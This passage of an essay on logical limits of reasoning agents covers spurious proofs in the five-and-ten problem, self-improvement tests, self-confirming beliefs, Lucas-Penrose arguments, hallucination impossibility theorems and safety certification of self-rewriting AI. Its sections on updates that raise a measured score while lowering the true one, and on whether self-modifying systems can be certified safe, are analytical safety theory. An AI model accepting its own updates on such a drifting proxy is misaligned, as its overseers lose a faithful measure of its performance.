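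Lederman also suggests that people believe a claim whenever they believe it under at least one guise. Williamson answers that this fails for degrees of confidence. Clara may be over 90% confident that Orwell wrote *1984* and under 10% confident that Blair did, but these are the same claim, which cannot have both probabilities. Williamson therefore leaves it vague how beliefs under guises combine into belief. Lederman and Jeremy Goodman prefer a theory in which the truth of a belief report depends on context, but Williamson thinks this theory allows such reports too many meanings.

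Williamson's reply about gorse is convincing for an agent that stores its beliefs as sentences. Such an agent applies its rules of inference to strings of symbols, so it cannot combine a belief about gorse with one about furze until it also stores "furze is gorse". Lederman's questions matter more to someone trying to predict the agent, who needs to know which guises it uses.

Williamson thinks that errors like these do not justify general scepticism. Vision also relies on heuristics, which cause optical illusions, yet people learn a great deal by looking. Whether a heuristic gives knowledge depends on its reliability in the case at hand.

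### Trusting a proof about one's own choice

An agent can choose between actions by proving what each one leads to and taking the best. This works well when the proofs concern only the outside world, but it can fail when the agent can also prove things about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. The agent and its world are two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's text:

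- The agent spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.
- The world pays $5 if the agent takes the $5, and $10 if it takes the $10.

Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

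1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is also true.
4. Therefore, if the agent finds a proof of P, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 only trace what the two programs do.
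5. By Löb's theorem, in its version for limited searches, the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but it mistakenly treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what taking the $10 would bring. The sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of such a sentence a spurious proof. The agent doesn't learn of its mistake from experience, because it never takes the $10.

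Using probabilities does not automatically help. To work out how likely a given result is if it takes an action, the agent would divide the probability that both happen by the probability that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, it has to divide zero by zero.

#### Partial repairs

One repair is for the agent to look for short proofs first and act on what they establish about the two payments. In this example, the agent can easily prove that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10, so it takes the $10. But suppose someone replaces the world with a program that behaves the same way and is much harder to analyse. The correct proofs become longer, while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

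The five-and-ten problem can remain even if possible hardware failures mean that a real agent is never certain what it will do. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce strange expectations. An agent that almost always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. It would then avoid turning right because it associates the turn with a malfunction.

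A better repair makes the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. For example, it can do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The spurious argument then fails at step 1, because finding the proof no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5. If the agent faces similar choices many times, it can also learn from experience that taking the $10 pays more.

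But trying an action unexpectedly can have different results from making a habit of it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose program the interviewer can read. An occasional random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have predicted it. An applicant who concluded from this that stealing is profitable, and planned to steal regularly, would not get the job.

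### Counting "no answer yet" as "no"

An agent can test whether a program finishes by running it for a fixed time and answering "no" if it hasn't finished by then. This usually works because most programs that finish do so quickly. For example, nearly all five-state Turing machines that halt do so quickly, but a limit of a million steps gives the wrong answer for the one that runs longest before halting.

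The same shortcut is tempting when an agent must decide whether to replace its own program, because no exact test exists. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a program a true score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no test that always gives an answer accepts all the replacements that score higher than the current program and no others.

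Suppose the current program outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, one can write a replacement that runs the test on its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a replacement that is no better than the current program or rejects one that is better. This result is close to Rice's theorem, and the same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another.

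Moser and colleagues also show that the agent still fails on some lists of proposals even if it only has to find one improvement, if there is one, and can read the program that writes the list. That program can propose one new candidate and otherwise repeat the current program. The candidate outputs 0 if the agent's search selects it and 1 if it does not. The search therefore either selects a candidate that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

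A test that tosses coins and is wrong with probability at most one third is also impossible. If it always finishes, another program can go through every possible series of tosses and work out the exact probability that the test accepts a replacement. If the second program accepts whenever this probability is at least one half, it would always be right without tossing coins.

#### What a time limit restores

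Suppose the agent counts an output only if it appears within T steps. It can generate a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit on generating each one, then run the current program and each proposal for T steps and choose the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always finishes, selects only programs with a higher measured score, and finds one if the proposals include one.

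The candidate that does the opposite of the verdict is no longer a problem. It has to run the whole search to determine the verdict, which takes more than T steps. Its measured score is therefore 0, and the search correctly passes over it.

These guarantees cover only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. In a case with ten tasks, the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually gets right, and the measured score is the number it gets right within the time limit.

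| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program fast at one task but wrong on another that the previous version got right slowly. The time-limited test doesn't detect the loss because the slow answer had already failed. All five updates pass the test, although together they halve the true score. None of these programs refers to itself or to the test.

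#### Repairs for the time limit

Moser and colleagues recommend rechecking occasionally with a longer time limit. If the new limit leaves enough time for the slow answers, version 0 scores 10 and version 5 scores 5. An agent that kept version 0 can then go back to it. But no fixed limit exposes every such series, because the slow answers could always take longer than the limit.

An agent can also accept only updates that come with a proof that the true score rises, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, the agent never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many genuine ones. A program can list all the updates that have such a proof. No program can list all the genuine improvements, because it would have to confirm that the current program scores 0 even when it does so by running forever, and no program can always confirm that. If only finitely many genuine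 improvements lacked a proof, a program could list them all by adding those to the provable ones.

A simpler precaution is to record "unknown" separately from "wrong". The agent would then know only that version 0's true score is between 0 and 10 and version 1's is between 1 and 9. These ranges overlap, so the test gives the agent no reason to accept the update. This avoids the drift, but the agent must also reject many updates that would help.

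### Beliefs that make themselves true

Learners often revise their beliefs until their predictions match what happens. A match is normally good evidence for the beliefs, because most events don't depend on what anyone predicted, but it is weaker evidence when a belief helps bring about what it predicts. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, mention Macbeth, who kills the king after witches tell him he will be king, and people who become rich by convincing others that they already are.

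Suppose everyone in a town will join a new social network if they expect at least half of their friends to join. An agent publishes a forecast that everyone believes. A forecast that everybody will join comes true, and so does a forecast that nobody will. An agent that revises its forecast only when it turns out wrong could keep predicting that nobody will join and be right every day, even though the network would have succeeded if the agent had predicted success.

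Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove that self-confirming explanations always exist if the language of explanations is rich enough. When the explanations are programs, this follows from the recursion theorem. Let P be a program that takes an explanation e and a situation y, and computes what will happen in y if people believe e. By the theorem, some program e gives the same output on every y as P gives on e and y, so this e correctly predicts the effects of believing it.

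The result seems to conflict with the example of the road builders, who build in the west if the map shows the east and in the east if it shows the west, so that every map of their route is wrong. A self-confirming program would have to give an answer that differs from itself, so it runs forever and gives none. The theorem therefore guarantees an explanation that is never wrong, but that explanation may not always make a prediction. Probabilities can help if the builders react gradually. If they choose the east route 20% of the time when the forecast gives it 80%, and in general with a probability of 100% minus the forecast, then a forecast of 50% is correct.

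#### Explanations that survive every observation

In a second theorem, Pavlovic and Pavlovic construct, for any process with hidden states, an explanation that predicts each visible result and how the explanation itself will change as the hidden state changes. No later observation of the process contradicts it. They call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable, and suggest that learning programs may arrive at "persistently unfalsifiable false beliefs".

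The theorem supports a weaker claim than this. Pavlovic and Pavlovic construct the explanation from the process itself, so it predicts the visible results correctly and passes every test. It can be wrong only about what is hidden. For example, a display that alternates between 0 and 1 may be connected to a simple switch, or to a counter that shows whether its current number is odd. Someone who wrongly believes there is a counter will never see evidence against it on the display. Pavlovic and Pavlovic acknowledge that they have tested their constructions only on toy examples.

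An agent can guard against self-confirming beliefs by asking whether an outcome would have been the same without its forecast. In the social network example, it could publish its forecast in some towns and keep it secret in others. When each of several forecasts would come true if people believed it, the agent can't choose between them on accuracy and has to compare their consequences. For beliefs about hidden states, it can look for a new kind of observation, for example by opening the case behind the display.

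### Which failures need self-reference?

All four shortcuts can fail because an easily computed measure differs from what the agent wants to know. Self-reference can also make them fail, except for the time limit, which requires only a measured score.

| Shortcut | Failure from self-reference | Failure from a cheap measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disquotation | the liar sentence | Clara's words stand in for what she believes about Orwell |
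| Trusting proofs about one's own choice | the spurious proof about the $10 | when the agent experiments, occasional thefts stand in for a habit of stealing |
| Counting "no answer yet" as "no" | none, although self-reference rules out the exact test that the time limit replaces | speed stands in for eventually being right |
| Keeping beliefs that come true | the forecast that brings about its own success | the display stands in for the mechanism behind it |

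The distinction affects which repairs can work. Opening the case reveals the mechanism, and a longer time limit reveals the losses in the ten-task example. But no amount of extra time or evidence can make disquotation safe for the liar sentence or produce an exact test for improvements. Limiting the language or the test can avoid those failures, but it leaves some questions unanswered or, with a time limit, allows the true score to fall unnoticed.

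## Do people or present AI systems escape these limits?

People would escape the limits on programs if human reasoning could do something that no program can. In 1961 the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's first theorem proves that it can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both claimed that for any machine said to match a human mathematician, the mathematician can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, although the machine cannot prove it.

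### Seeing that a Gödel sentence is true

*The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out a basic form of the argument. Here it is for a mathematician, Anna, who accepts the axioms of PA:

1. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that Anna accepts.
2. If Anna's mind is equivalent to a program, a program can list S and everything that follows from it.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence G that does not follow from S.
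4. Anna can go through the proof of the theorem and see that G is true. She therefore accepts G, so G is in S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Anna's mind is not equivalent to a program.

The theorem supports step 3 only if S is consistent, since an inconsistent S proves every sentence, including G. Anna can therefore see that G is true only if she knows that S is consistent, and the argument doesn't show how she could know this.

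Putnam had made this objection in 1960. Let T be the theory of the machine that supposedly matches Anna. Anna can prove that if T is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. But T can prove this too, as the proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows. T cannot prove its own consistency, and Anna may not be able to prove it either.

Lucas thought people could assume they are consistent because they give up a contradiction once they notice it, but this does not rule out contradictions nobody has noticed. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Rosser each proposed systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. A program can also withdraw beliefs when it finds a contradiction, as Chao and Seraji's trial-and-error agent does. That agent can even prove from its settled beliefs that those beliefs are consistent.

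To construct G, Anna also has to know the program that lists the beliefs in S. She can believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without knowing what that program is. Putnam pointed out in his review of Penrose's second book that a program matching human mathematicians might be too complicated for anyone to understand.

The argument would still fail if someone found the program. Suppose a program can decide which sentences Anna believes, and she believes that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow in PA from the sentences this program accepts. *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses Löb's theorem to show that 1 + 1 = 3 then follows from her beliefs.

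Penrose's 1994 book adds an argument in which a mathematician supposes "I am machine F" and works out what follows. The argument still relies on the mathematician's certainty that human reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mathematician is a machine. The knower paradox arises in much the same way.

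Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticised this whole family of arguments in 1998. According to the summary in Charlesworth's *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they objected that a generally intelligent agent could be fallible or even inconsistent. They also objected that the arguments apply the notion of "the method mathematicians use to correctly decide problems" to themselves, which can produce the same incoherence as the liar sentence. Turing had drawn a different lesson from the theorems in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the theorems don't establish how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

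### Gödel's either-or conclusion

In his 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are questions about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations that no human proof could settle.

Suppose a program can list every sentence of arithmetic that people could ever prove, and suppose all these sentences are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, the list leaves out some true sentence, and later work showed that at least one such sentence is always about polynomial equations. The list also leaves out that sentence's negation, which is false, so people could never prove or refute the sentence.

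Gödel favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. His either-or claim is about ideal mathematicians with unlimited time who never make mistakes. If human proofs contain errors, the program's list may be inconsistent, in which case the incompleteness theorem does not apply to it.

In 2018 the philosopher Peter Koellner stated precise assumptions about truth and about what an ideal mathematician can know, and derived Gödel's either-or from them. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that such assumptions are compatible with the ideal mathematician being a machine. The mathematician could even know that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which one. Koellner concluded that Lucas and Penrose had not established the first alternative.

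### Agents that make mistakes

Charlesworth looked for a theorem that would also cover fallible agents. Let A be an agent, human or artificial, and let S be a piece of software. Roughly, the Comprehensibility Theorem states that if A can prove certain facts about how correctly S answers halting questions, then A can also prove that S fails to settle some halting question that A settles.

Suppose A can prove that S never gives a wrong answer about halting. A can then write the usual program K, which does the opposite of whatever S predicts about it. Any answer S gave about K would be wrong, so A can conclude that S never answers and that K waits forever for an answer, which settles a question that S cannot.

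A therefore cannot prove such facts about software that settles every halting question A can settle. The theorem applies equally to an artificial A, so it gives people no advantage over machines.

A may make any number of mistakes elsewhere, but only correct proofs count, and they must be in a formal system that proves no false sentence of arithmetic. The theorem therefore still requires the proof system, rather than the agent, to be sound.

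Charlesworth later proved a version of Gödel's either-or that assumes nothing about the agent's reliability. Either no program can reproduce the agent's answers, or the agent fails to answer some halting question correctly. This follows directly from the undecidability of the halting problem. Its conclusion is much weaker than Gödel's, since an agent can satisfy the second alternative just by making a mistake.

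### Must language models give false answers?

Lucas's proposed escape is not available to a language model, because a language model is a program. It may assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in another. Its assertions then do not form a consistent theory, so the incompleteness theorems do not apply to them, but diagonal arguments about programs still apply to the model.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a diagonal argument to argue that language models will always "hallucinate" (produce false statements that sound plausible). They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

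Suppose a program can list all the models under consideration, counting each stage of training as a separate model. List all possible questions too. Now choose the correct answer to question 0 so that it differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 so that it differs from model 1's, and so on. Here is the start of such a list for yes-or-no questions, with the answers that matter in bold:

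| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **no** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The last row is the diagonal step, which makes every model on the list wrong at least once. A program can compute the correct answers by running the models, so the theorem does not depend on uncomputable facts. Putnam's argument against computable predictors works the same way.

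Xu and colleagues strengthen the result by making the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many questions, including every question from some point on. These "correct answers" depend on what the models output, unlike ordinary facts such as the capital of France. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and acknowledges that the proof assumes a standard of correctness defined outside the set of models.

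The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. The theorem therefore shows that no model on the list answers everything correctly, but a model could still avoid making false statements by abstaining, as Panigrahy and Sharan's accurate systems do.

#### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the diagonal argument by showing that a single standard of correctness can make every possible model wrong about infinitely many questions. But they also prove that a developer can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be.

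The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose 99.9% of the questions people ask have at most 100 characters. There are finitely many such questions, so a table could contain a correct answer to each. A model that used this table would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, even if it got every longer question wrong.

No one could build the table, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that errors will become rare in practice. It does undermine the claim that diagonalisation explains the errors people encounter. Suzuki and colleagues attribute those errors to the training data or the algorithm. The guarantee also holds only when questions arrive with the expected probabilities, so someone who deliberately looks for the model's mistakes may find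 many more.

An undecidable question does not force a model to answer falsely either. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that standard set theory neither proves nor refutes it.

Some impossibility results about language models have no logical connection to Gödel's theorems. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the components of a model as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge. Under certain conditions, no way of combining their contributions can simultaneously report the knowledge truthfully, avoid unearned confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best answer. Karpowicz calls the comparison with Gödel a "historical analogy" and states that the paper's results do not follow from Gödel's.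 The paper's results concern confidence, and an overconfident answer can still be correct.

### Can anyone certify a general AI system?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the theorems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The paper then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide, for every agent within the budget, whether that agent is AGI.

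The budget undermines this part of the argument because Rice's theorem does not cover what a program does within a fixed number of steps. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a computable score, a program can run any agent on every task until the agent's steps run out, then compute whether the agent meets the standard. Majumdar's theorem is therefore false in this case, although the computation might take too long to be useful.

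Majumdar also claims, in the style of Tarski, that no sound theory has a formula it can prove for exactly the agents that are AGI. If one did, Majumdar argues, a program could decide which agents are AGI by searching for a proof of the formula or its negation. This argument fails because the theory might prove neither for an agent that isn't AGI, so the search might never end. For example, PA proves "p halts" for exactly the programs that halt, yet no program can decide halting.

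Majumdar proves that an agent's average score depends on the mixture of tasks, and that its guaranteed score across all mixtures is its score on its worst task. This is a good reason to ask which tasks a claim about AGI covers. The result doesn't support the further conclusion that self-improvement based on an agent's own certification is "ill-posed". An agent that can't judge every possible change can still limit its approval to the changes for which it finds a proof, as Amin's interpreter does.

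Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to safety, which is possible here because the programs have no time limit. No method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour is safe, or whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one could in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all finite systems.

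The paper then concludes that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing its behaviour, can have a lasting safety certificate. This does not follow, because designers don't need a method that works for every program. They can choose a system for which they have a proof. Suppose a system can run and rewrite any program, but its output passes through a fixed component that it cannot alter. The component lets through "yes" and "no" and replaces everything else with "no". A short proof shows that the system will never output anything but "yes" or "no", even if it keeps changing which questions get which answer.

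Gumbau Mezquita classes shields like this as sacrifices, for example of the system's freedom to modify itself. Such sacrifices are a drawback of certification, but they do not prove that it is impossible. It is harder to find a property that captures what people mean by safety and to prove that a useful system has it. Rice's theorem does not establish whether this can be done.

Citing Gödel can also make a result seem more significant when it does not depend on his theorems. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) considers an endless series of AI systems, each of which can solve every task the previous one could. The share of tasks solved never falls from one system to the next and cannot exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually approach zero. The same is true of any quantity that never falls and has an upper limit, and the systems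 could still come arbitrarily close to solving every task. The logical theorems appear only in a separate part of the paper, which applies the first incompleteness theorem to each system in the series.

### AI proofs of famous conjectures

AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

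On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean. The result concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computing the determinant of a table with n rows takes a number of additions and multiplications polynomial in n. According to Aaronson, the proofs show that the permanent takes more than any polynomial number, though their lower bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

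Gödel's first theorem never ruled out either proof. It implies that Lean's axioms, if consistent, leave some sentences undecided, but it gives no reason to think that the two statements proved are among them. The proofs do not weaken the theorem either, since Lean's logic still has a Gödel sentence. A program that listed every possible Lean proof would eventually have reached both proofs, but only after an absurdly long time. The AI systems found them in a practical amount of time, so they made progress against the limits of time and memory.

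The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, is more closely related to incompleteness. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts, and true claims of this kind can be unprovable. Until November 2026, nobody could rule out that the hypothesis was true but unprovable in standard set theory. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge then used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The proof removes that doubt for one program but not for others, such as Antihydra.

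This counts against an informal idea that often accompanies Lucas's and Penrose's argument, that finding a deep new proof takes insight that only people have. It doesn't refute the argument itself, since both accepted that machines can prove theorems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that its proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by a human.

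Like Amin's interpreter, people who accept such a theorem because Lean has checked it rely on Lean's logic without requiring it to prove its own soundness.
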